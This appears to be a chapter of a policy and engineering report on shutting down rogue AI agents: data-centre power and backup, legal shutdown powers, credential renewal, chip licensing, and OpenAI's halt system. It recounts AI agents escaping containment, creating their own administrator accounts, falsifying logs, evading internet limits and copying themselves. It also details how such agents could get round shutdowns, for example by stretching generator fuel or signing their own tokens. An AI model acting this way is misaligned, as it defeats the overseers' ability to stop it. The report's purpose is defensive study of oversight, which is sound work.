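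A government can put pressure on a chip factory by restricting skilled maintenance. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting certain advanced chip production in China without a licence, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American equipment makers had pulled staff out of the memory manufacturer YMTC. YMTC kept producing chips and later brought out more advanced ones. It had its own engineers to take over, and a factory run by robots might not. Still, the case suggests that a factory with some skills and stocks of its own can keep running for a long time without outside technicians.

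Chips are also light enough to stockpile. An owner, or an agent with a company's purchasing account, could order several years' supply before anyone had a reason to object, because the seller would see a normal order from a data centre. Chip makers could refuse further orders once they knew who was buying. This would limit how many new machines a self-maintaining system could add, but it wouldn't affect the machines already running or the spares in stock.

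## Cutting the power: backup supplies and legal authority

Refusing to supply spare parts might take years to stop a data centre. Cutting its electricity can be far quicker, but only if someone with the authority to do so opens the right breaker.

### From the grid to the chip

A large data centre takes electricity from the grid through a substation, which lowers the voltage. Switchgear, a bank of heavy circuit breakers, divides the supply between buildings and halls. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which stores enough energy to cover the first moments of a power failure. Generators, usually diesel, take over if the failure lasts longer.

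The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three kinds of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A central unit supplies 2–5 megawatts (MW) from a bank of batteries. A rack-mounted unit supplies 3–4 kilowatts from a battery beside the servers. The third kind uses the momentum of a heavy spinning flywheel to generate electricity while a diesel engine starts. All three are meant to keep the servers running when the grid supply fails, whether because of a storm or a government order.

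| Where someone cuts the power | What loses its supply | What can keep the servers running |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's substation | The whole site, and sometimes its neighbours | UPS, then generators |
| Site's main switchgear | One or more buildings | UPS, then generators |
| Output of a central UPS | A hall, or part of one | A second supply route, or batteries in the racks |
| Emergency power-off | One computer room, usually including its cooling | Rack batteries, unless the button disconnects them too |
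| Single rack | The servers in that rack | Nothing, once any rack battery is off |

An emergency power-off is a button, typically beside a door, that cuts the supply to a whole computer room. It cuts off the generators and central batteries as well as the grid, so it can stop the servers at once. Many operators dislike these buttons because people have pressed them by accident, and the US electrical code lets a site do without one if it follows other wiring rules. Staff at such a site need to know which breakers to open, and in what order. Disconnecting the grid starts the generators unless staff have already disabled them, in which case the batteries run down within minutes.

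Some new data centres will have their own power stations. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes 4,000 MW of gas generators for a campus in Utah, and plans for a Texas complex with four nuclear reactors and three gas plants. A utility cannot cut power to a site that has no grid connection. Closing the gas pipeline would stop the gas plants, but a reactor typically runs for 18 months or more between refuellings, so people would have to shut it down or disconnect it from the servers. In Louisiana, however, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants to power a Meta data centre, so it will still control the main supply.

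### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Faults on power lines in Virginia have tested backup supplies by accident three times since 2024.

| | 10 July 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Failed surge protector on a power line | Fault on a power line | Conductor pulled loose from its fitting |
| Demand that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | 1,500–1,800 MW | About 3,800 MW |
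| Data centres involved | 60–70 | About 40 | Not reported |
| Return to the grid | Most stayed off for hours | Not reported | Within 30 minutes |

Sources differ on the 2024 count. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, lists about 60 connection points, while Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, report about 70 data centres. For February 2025, the regional grid operator PJM gives about 1,500 MW, but NERC's chief engineer put the figure at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

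In July 2024, automatic equipment tried repeatedly to restore the damaged line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Many data centres had controls that counted the dips. After three within a minute, these controls typically switched the site to backup power and kept it there until a person switched it back. The grid lost about 1,260 MW of demand at the third dip and did not regain it for hours.

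The 2026 fault had a larger effect. The first data centres to disconnect removed 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the grid voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such load transfer PJM has experienced.

These customers were disconnected by their own equipment, not by a utility. The grid could still supply power, and PJM complained that the equipment had disconnected too readily. The faults are therefore good evidence that backup systems take over automatically, even at dozens of sites at once. They are much weaker evidence of how long those systems last, because the operators reconnected to the grid when they chose to. The 2026 fault shows only that backup can last for up to half an hour, and the 2024 fault that it can last for some hours.

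They also show how a sudden cut would affect everyone else. When a large amount of demand disappears, power stations briefly produce too much, and frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026, PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, with no significant effect on reliability, so the grid could probably cope with abruptly losing one large site. Disconnecting both of the main clusters in northern Virginia could remove about 6,400 MW, far more than PJM has ever had to handle. Engineers could disconnect them in stages, but the first stage might warn an agent running at a site due to be cut off later.

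### Illustration 7: making the fuel last

Even a few hours of backup power could give an agent like Palisade's time to copy itself elsewhere, and most data centres store enough fuel to run for much longer. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for two or three days.

That figure assumes the site carries on using power at its normal rate. If the stored fuel can generate E megawatt-hours and the site draws P megawatts, the reserve is

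B = E / P hours.

A 50 MW site with 48 hours of fuel can generate 2,400 megawatt-hours. If someone turns off everything except 5 MW of servers and cooling, the same fuel lasts 480 hours, or 20 days. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 5 MW can run several hundred. The real gain would be smaller, since generators use more fuel per kilowatt-hour at low load and each may have its own tank. But an agent that controls the software assigning work to servers could still make the fuel last considerably longer by shutting down other customers' programs.

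The generators depend on people to deliver diesel, so the authorities could cut the power by stopping deliveries, but this would be slow. Opening a breaker between the generators and the servers would take minutes.

### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University list six responses to an AI system that has escaped control. They put cutting grid power last because it is the most costly and least precise.

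| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect from the network voluntarily; revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
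| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

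An operator at step 4 has more control over a shutdown than a utility at step 6, the last step. The operator can open the breakers inside the building, downstream of the batteries and generators, and can choose which racks to turn off. The utility can do neither, so it makes sense to turn to it only when nobody who controls the building will help.

Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, or it may be unable to. An agent may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable agent could cause all four, for example by deceiving or threatening the people who would give the order, so they are more likely to coincide than independent accidents would be.

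In the main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model from its developer, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent on leased servers in a shared data centre. The developer cannot switch off the modified agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of its access, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile, it gives the firm false logs.

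The example is invented, but OpenAI's agents did part of this in July, when they created their own administrator accounts. In the example, the first three steps of the ladder have failed, but the building's owner can still turn off the firm's racks without affecting anyone else. Cutting grid power would be far worse, because the whole building would keep running on backup power until the fuel ran out, and then every tenant would lose power.

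If the owner refuses, the authorities can ask a court for an order. US federal judges can grant a temporary one without hearing the other side when the harm is immediate, which also avoids warning the agent. But the judge needs evidence, and the owner could, in good faith, produce logs with no sign of a problem.

### Why a power order might fail

The Brown paper identifies five failure modes for such an order, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

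Draft NERC rules may make it a little easier to locate an agent running at one of the largest computing sites. Owners and operators would have to register if their site draws at least 50 megawatts and connects at 100 kilovolts or more. Officials would then know whom to call about a given building, but not which tenant was running the agent. An agent can also run at a much smaller site.

All of this assumes, as Colgan and colleagues acknowledge, that the agent can't set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and orders a shutdown. A power cut is therefore useful only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where a moderately dangerous system runs on known hardware and can't move quickly. In a much graver emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but they would still have to deal with the backup generators.

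### When the agent has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Michael Vermeer of RAND (2025), considers three measures that one country could in principle take alone and at short notice against a rogue AI already operating worldwide.

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by detonating a nuclear weapon far above the ground. The pulse can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area, so it would affect hospitals and water companies as well as the agent's servers. Shielded equipment might survive. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonation for the start of a war.

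A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage. It would separate the copies from one another and stop them from reaching new machines, but any copy that had its own weights and electricity would keep running. The internet has no central switch, so a government would have to disrupt thousands of independent networks or the systems that direct traffic between them. The people hunting for the copies would also lose their communications.

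The third measure is to release specialised AI programs to find and disrupt the rogue system. Hall calls these "hunter/killer" agents and describes the idea as far more speculative than ordinary containment. They might be more selective than a pulse or a shutdown, but they would have to break into other people's computers on a large scale, and whoever released them would need a reliable way to stop them afterwards.

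Each of these would be harder to justify than cutting off a few data centres early, even on uncertain evidence. But governments haven't settled what evidence would be enough. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs matter most. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

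OpenAI had the same problem on a smaller scale in June 2026, when its on-call staff saw what the agents were doing and advised that the evaluation could continue. A government would face that decision with less information and more at stake. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

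### Who can order a shutdown in the United States

American electricity law offers no quick way to cut power to a rogue AI. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules don't provide for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a program in one building harming people thousands of miles away. Utilities can generally cut off a customer immediately for dangerous wiring, and after notice for unpaid bills. Neither ground would apply to a data centre running a rogue agent if its wiring was safe and its bills were paid.

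The federal government has emergency powers over electricity. During a winter storm in January 2026, the energy secretary authorised two grid operators and the utility Duke Energy to direct data centres and other large users to run their backup generators (Luke and Harrison, 2026). This set a precedent for giving data centres orders at short notice, but the orders took them off the grid while keeping them running. The authorisation relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which covers temporary connections and the generation and delivery of electricity, so using it to cut off a customer's power would require a much broader reading of the law.

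Another provision lets the secretary order measures to protect the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency. Such an emergency might include an agent attacking power stations, but probably not one extorting money from hospitals. A 1934 law allows the president to close wire communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Nobody has tested whether it would justify disconnecting a data centre from the internet because of an AI system.

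Officials have moved faster by pressuring developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The block worked because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed, but it would not have stopped a copy on someone else's server.

State laws add little legal authority to shut AI systems down. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The later California and New York laws on advanced AI focus on safety plans and incident reports, and give no official the power to order a shutdown.

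The AI Kill Switch Act would create a direct federal power. Its main terms are:

| Provision | What the bill proposes |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train |
| Standing duty | Keep the ability to stop the model, cut off users and shut the system down |
| Trigger for an order | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
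| Who gives the order | Department of Homeland Security |
| Possible measures | Throttling, limiting access, suspension or complete shutdown |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day for violations such as lacking the ability, and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order |

The company thresholds come from Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, and the triggers come from TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, on Representative Ted Lieu's website, adds that companies would have to report certain incidents and preserve the model's weights and records.

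The larger penalty would deter a small company more than a big one. A $20 million penalty is about 15 days' revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, but only about three and a half hours' revenue for one earning $50 billion. The bigger developer might well pay it while contesting an order in court.

The bill also fits the leased-server example badly. A mid-sized firm would probably fall below the thresholds, so the order would go to the developer, which can't reach the agent. Read strictly, the bill might forbid developers to license their models unless they keep a way to stop every copy. That would help with future licences, but not with weights already published or stolen. Colgan and colleagues complain more broadly that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

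### Europe and Britain

Among existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that AI systems can be stopped. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can safely halt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The Act also lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Both provisions work only if the provider can still reach its system, and neither covers a building's electricity supply.

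*Alex Sobel's amendment* sets out a change to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have allowed ministers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an AI emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, the powers were intended for a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net".

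The government's position shifted in the autumn of 2026. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Ten days later, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

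On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection could help Britain detect a dangerous system earlier, but would not itself give Britain the ability to turn one off.

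British ministers may be able to fall back on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. They would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law might not be enough. No government has used the Act against an AI system.

### The case for and against a legal power

Supporters of a kill-switch law point out that companies have no general duty to be able to stop their own systems. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, a release from Lieu's office, that kill switches would also be good for business: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Customers may trust an agent more if its maker can halt it, but if that trust were enough of an incentive, companies would already be building reliable off-switches without a law.

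Vermeer doubts that they would use one, telling Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", because a shutdown costs a company money and gives its competitors an advantage. This is probably the best argument for letting a government order the shutdown. A company that thinks an alarm is false has a strong incentive to delay, and the people whom the delay might harm have no say in the decision.

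Opponents worry that a kill switch could be misused. The *Washington Examiner* ran an opinion piece titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). This could happen, for example, if a criminal, a hostile state or the rogue agent itself gained control of the shutdown system. The more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on a few AI models, the more damage a false order would do. A government could also use a shutdown order against a company it disliked. These risks are good reasons to require several people to approve an order and to let a court review it quickly. They are weaker arguments against having a shutdown power at all, since attackers can already shut down services by other means.

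Some researchers think the image of a kill switch is misleading. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is a collection of actions, which depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the idea of a single switch "reductive". Both criticisms apply well to a global shutdown, but less well to a rented rack with one breaker.

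How sure officials need to be depends partly on whether the switch works. Suppose a shutdown costs C, the harm it might prevent is H, and it succeeds with probability s. If officials compare only the expected costs, they should act when the probability that the danger is real exceeds

p = C / (sH).

Suppose a shutdown costs $100 million (C) and the harm it could prevent is $10 billion (H), both invented figures. If a switch inside the building works nine times in ten, officials should use it when the danger is more than about 1% likely. If a grid cut costs the same but works only one time in ten, they should wait until the danger is 10% likely, and by then the agent may have had time to move. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold regular exercises for such emergencies. If the data centre's electricians took part, they could find out beforehand which breaker leaves the generators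 connected, which would cheaply raise the chance that a shutdown works (s).

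## Designs that keep human approval necessary

Owners can run a drill to find out which breaker stops a data centre. They can also set up the site so that an AI system stops unless people keep approving something it needs. Each design below tries to make one upkeep input depend on human approval.

| Design | What people supply | How an agent might get round it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | A renewal every few hours | Sign its own, or use one that never expires | In wide use, but software usually does the renewing |
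| Inventory of agents | An entry before an agent can run | Run inside a program that is already on the list | OpenAI tracks its research workloads this way |
| Separate authority to create accounts | A second person's consent | Take over an administrator's account | Common in banks and large firms |
| Spending limits | Money, in small amounts | Earn or steal more | In use |
| Identity checks by compute providers | A verified customer | Find an accomplice or a lax provider | In use at some providers |
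| Manual breakers | A hand to restore the power | Move before anyone opens the breaker | In use to protect electricians |
| Separate control of robots and spares | Parts and permission to fit them | Stockpile parts | Untested as an off-switch |
| Licensed chips | A signed licence | Use older chips | Published designs |
| Conditions on grid connection | Permission to connect | Run at a site with its own power station | Proposed |

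### Credentials that a person renews

An agent's access token usually carries an expiry time and a digital signature from a token server. Before the token expires, the controller asks for a new one, which most servers issue automatically. Amazon's cloud, for example, gives programs temporary credentials that typically last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, and the programs renew them without human involvement. An owner can require human approval by making the server wait until a staff member confirms each renewal, perhaps by touching a security key. If nobody confirms, the agent loses its access when the current token expires.

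Suppose n agents each hold an access token that lasts L hours, and staff must approve every renewal. Staff then have to give 24n/L approvals a day. If they stop at a random moment, each agent keeps its access for L/2 hours on average, and for L hours at most. With 500 agents and one-hour tokens, agents keep access for an average of half an hour after approvals stop, but staff must give 12,000 approvals a day. At two minutes each, that would keep 50 people busy full time. One-day tokens cut the work to about 17 hours a day but raise the average remaining access to 12 hours.

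Approving whole jobs takes less time. If the same 500 agents work on ten jobs, renewing each job's approval every hour takes 240 approvals a day, or about eight hours' work. But the approver then knows even less about what each agent is doing.

The design fails if an agent can sign tokens itself, as OpenAI's agents could in July once they had the package server's key. Owners can keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. The device must also require a person's touch, because an agent in control of the token server could otherwise use it to sign tokens. Owners also have to find and cancel permanent passwords and keys, since an agent that holds one never needs a renewal. Even a well-behaved agent stops working if the approver sleeps through an alarm at 3 a.m.

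### Lists, accounts and spending limits

Staff can withhold a renewal only from an agent they know about, and OpenAI probably had no complete list of its agents in July. A company that compiles such a list by asking its teams will miss some agents. It can do better by having the software that assigns chips block unlisted programs from starting on those chips.

This has two weaknesses. If the list becomes unavailable, no new work can start, including urgent work. An entry also identifies a job without showing what its agents are doing. OpenAI's staff had started the July evaluation themselves, so those agents would have been on the list.

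The same agents created 22 administrator accounts. Many firms require one person to request an account and another to approve it, mainly to prevent fraud. Under the same rule, an agent can ask for a new account but can't grant itself one. An agent that takes over an administrator's account may be able to switch the rule off, so approvals have to be handled on a system that ordinary administrators can't change. The rule also delays staff, which is a particular problem when someone needs access quickly in an emergency.

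A spending limit works best as a prepaid balance or a card that declines further charges. Many cloud budget tools only send a warning when spending passes a threshold, and the server keeps running. An enforced limit also restricts how many copies of an agent can run. An agent that costs $15 a day, like those in OpenLife, could pay for itself and two copies under a $50 daily limit, but only for itself under a $20 limit. The $20 limit will also stop the agent on an unusually busy day, when its customers need it most.

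Spending limits don't cover money an agent gets from elsewhere. This gap is small for an honest agent, since OpenLife's agents earned almost nothing. But an agent that uses a stolen credential spends the victim's money, so the limit never applies.

### Identity checks by compute providers

A provider can ask a new customer for identity documents, check them against a company register and a payment method, and have an employee review anything odd. Some providers do this for large orders, while others accept just an email address and payment in cryptocurrency. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers.

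A check that an agent will eventually pass can still help, because it delays the agent. If an agent can set up on a rented server in one hour and the provider's review takes a day, R rises from 1 hour to 25. An eight-hour token would then expire long before the new server was ready. The delay disappears if the agent opened its account a month earlier, so providers would also need to check again when a small customer suddenly rents many chips.

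An accomplice can still pass the check for an agent, but doing so leaves investigators a name and a payment record. Honest customers lose time and some privacy, and those without the right documents may lose access.

### Breakers, robots and spare parts

Large circuit breakers often have motors so that operators can open and close them from a control room. Software that can close a breaker can undo a shutdown. A safer arrangement lets software open the breaker but requires a person to close it by hand.

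American workplace rules generally require electricians and others servicing dangerous equipment to switch it off and secure the switch, usually with a personal padlock. A data centre could use the same padlocks after an emergency shutdown, provided the locked breaker also cuts power from the batteries and generators. A maintenance robot could not then turn the power back on by mistake. False alarms would cause longer outages, because customers would have to wait until someone reached the site with the key. The padlock also would not stop a copy of the AI system that had left the data centre before the breaker opened.

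An owner could put the robots' movement controls on a separate network and keep spare parts in a store that opens only with a person's badge. The robots could reseat and clean connectors freely, since neither job uses up a part. They would need permission to fit a new part or to reconnect anything a person had disconnected. Microsoft wants to cut repairs to minutes, but some would take hours again if the robots had to wait for a person to open the store.

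Controlling the parts store makes a difference mostly over months. The four robots in the earlier example use one kit of parts about every five weeks. With 20 kits on hand, it would take about 121 weeks before only one robot still worked. If the storekeeper releases two kits at a time, that falls to about 31 weeks. An agent with purchasing rights could bypass the storekeeper by having parts delivered straight to the robots, so ordering needs separate approval.

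### Chips that stop without a licence

There is a fairly detailed engineering literature on proposed chips that need regular permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic scheme, called offline licensing. A licence acts as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another licence.

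Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a design that would put thousands of small "security blocks" on each chip. It relies on a pair of matching keys. The authoriser, which might be a regulator, keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer builds the public key into the chip, where it can check a signature but can't create one. Each block then works as follows:

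1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with the private key. The signed message is the licence.
3. The block uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and matches the nonce it sent.
4. If so, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation subtracts one, and at zero the block stops the piece of the chip it controls.

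The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128 possible values. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 3.65 × 10^13 nonces. The chance that a new nonce matched any of these would be about 10^-25.

Thousands of blocks make physical attacks much harder, because an attacker must defeat every block without damaging the circuits around it. If an attacker has a 99% chance of defeating each block, the chance of defeating all of 1,000 blocks is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which would not hold if every block shared a design flaw. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on one chip.

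One design uses no cryptography, in case quantum computers break the signature scheme. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence, which would take roughly 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second.

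Each block of the hardware would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. Engineers have built compact versions of the main components, the random number generator and the signature checker, but Petrie's paper presents a design for the whole system and does not report tests of a finished chip.

A version in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, could arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) aims for a design that manufacturers could deploy within a year, ideally as an update to chips already sold. The chip would track how much computing it does and halt when it passed the licensed amount. Petrie warns that a skilled physical attack on a single weak point might defeat such a design. The more secure hardware would spread slowly because new chips take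 years to design and longer to replace old ones, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### What a licence would do to a rogue agent

The cryptography does not require a person to take part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips "checking in" for licence extensions either digitally or through people. If a company's server requests licences automatically and the authoriser's server grants them automatically, a rogue agent's chips will get licences too.

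The designers mostly wanted to stop thieves and smugglers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises earlier proposals because they guard against people who should not have a chip, but not against an AI model running on a chip that its owner is entitled to have. Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but a rogue agent might need only eight.

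Petrie suggests licences valid for days, so that chips keep working while engineers repair a broken network. An agent could also keep running for those days, which is far longer than Palisade's agents needed to copy themselves. Refusing to renew a two-day licence therefore wouldn't stop an agent that could move to an unlicensed chip. If nearly all suitable chips needed licences, however, the new machine would need one too, and R could become very long. Chip licensing would be a weak off-switch in its first years, but would become much stronger once the old unlicensed chips had worn out.

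In Petrie's design, the usage allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so even after a brief power cut the chip needs a new licence before it can compute. A useful side effect is that a person who opened the right breaker for one second could stop an agent until the authoriser agreed to a restart. An accidental power cut would also stop a hospital's chips, and it might take down the connection they needed to request new licences.

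### Conditions on a grid connection

Some AI safety advocates want utilities to withhold power from large data centres until the sites prove that they can shut down. The utility would wait for a certificate from a competent authority, much as utilities already wait for an electrical inspection before connecting a new building. It would not have to judge any AI model itself. At a data centre, the inspector could start the generators, open the emergency breaker and check that the servers stop.

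Governments already attach other conditions to data centres' grid connections. Ireland expects new data centres to provide generating capacity, and Singapore makes developers compete for a limited allocation. Québec's electric utility, Hydro-Québec, has separate terms for cryptocurrency mining, which shows that a power company can treat customers differently according to what their computers do. None of these rules requires shutdown equipment.

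The utility has the most influence before it connects a site. Afterwards, the operator could add batteries that keep the servers on when the certified breaker opens, so the inspector would have to return regularly. Each test would interrupt customers unless the operator moved their work elsewhere first. The condition would also not cover small sites or those with their own power stations, such as the gas-powered campus in Utah.

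### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI has the best-documented halt system in operation. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research machines. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other parts of its infrastructure fail, and to cut off the models' output if the system itself crashes. An agent therefore can't keep running by crashing the system, but a fault in the system can interrupt much ordinary research.

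The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to act. The total time that an agent misbehaves is

T = D + J + H,

where D is the time to detect the problem, J the time to decide what to do and H the time to halt the agent. A faster halt reduces only H. In July, OpenAI's agents had internet access for 11.5 days before the alert that led to their shutdown, and a 35-second halt would not have brought that alert forward at all.

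OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set targets for D and J. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. With a 35-second halt, the whole sequence takes up to about 61 minutes, of which the halt is 1%. This total is still slightly longer than Palisade's agents took, on average, for each step of their chain. The targets don't cover activity that the monitoring misses.

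An incident soon tested the new arrangements. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that on 20 September an agent doing an information-search task got past its internet restrictions. It used its access to a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, to send questions to a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

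Detection was quick this time, and nearly all the delay came from the halt. With a working 35-second halt, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes instead of about 2 hours and 48 minutes. Together, the two incidents are a good reason to improve both detection and the halt, since a company can't know in advance which will fail next.

### The September pause

After the escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. Kahn reports that it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break the system. It resumed frontier training on 1 October, without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That article dates the escape to 2 September, almost certainly in error. OpenAI did not resume work on the model that had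 escaped. TechSpot reports that it planned to train a new one from scratch.

The pause made human approval necessary for a whole class of models, and it lasted less than two weeks. The effect of an earlier restriction is a rough guide to how disruptive such a pause is. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra models to more secure machines after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up about 85% of the loss, which implies that total use fell by about 2%.

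A company can stop one model and use its chips for other work, which should make managers more willing to stop it. But this means a pause may not reduce the total amount of AI work, so anyone who expects it to should check what the chips are being used for.

Detailed results from planned shutdown drills are hard to find. RAND's exercise tested how officials would make decisions and involved no servers to switch off. KSL reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October, but finding vulnerabilities doesn't test whether staff can stop an agent that has exploited them. A useful drill would release a harmless test agent without telling the staff on duty. The published results would include how long staff took to notice the agent, how long they took to stop it, and which copies or credentials they missed.

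Staff can also limit what an agent can reach before anyone notices what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, puts sandboxes first among its safeguards during research. A sandbox with no way out would have made the 11.5 days in July far less harmful, even if detection had been just as slow.

### Illustration 8: one agent in a server room

A firm runs a software-maintenance agent on an eight-chip server in its own building. The server also runs an open-weight model, which the agent's controller needs a token to use. Like many systems, the software that serves the model checks only a token's signature and expiry time, so staff can't cancel a token early. The agent would need 6 hours to set up a copy on a rented server. Except where noted, the figures are invented.

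| Input | Who can renew it | Reserve | Time to replace it | Does refusal stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, from a breaker below the batteries and generators | Electrician with the padlock key | None | 6 hours | Yes |
| Token for using the model | Duty manager, every 8 hours | Up to 8 hours | 5 minutes | No |
| Internet connection | Network engineer | Not needed to run on site | No other route | No, but the agent can't leave |
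| Prepaid account, $500 a week | Finance officer | Not needed to run on site | Months, judging by OpenLife | No |
| Spare parts | Technician with the store key | Months | 6 hours | No |

The breaker works, but it would also cut off the firm's payroll and telephones, so staff might hesitate to use it. Refusing the token should stop only the agent, but this fails because the firm gave the agent an administrator account on the token server to repair faults there. The agent can use that account to issue itself a token in five minutes. The duty manager could refuse every request without realising that the agent no longer needed approval.

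To correct this, the firm removes the account and moves the signing key to a device that works only when a manager touches it. The agent can no longer replace the token, so it has to replace the whole arrangement, which takes 6 hours. But a new token lasts 8 hours, so if the manager decides to stop renewing at a random moment, the agent has enough time to finish the replacement in a quarter of cases. The firm also shortens the token to 4 hours. R is then always longer than W + B, so refusing to renew always works.

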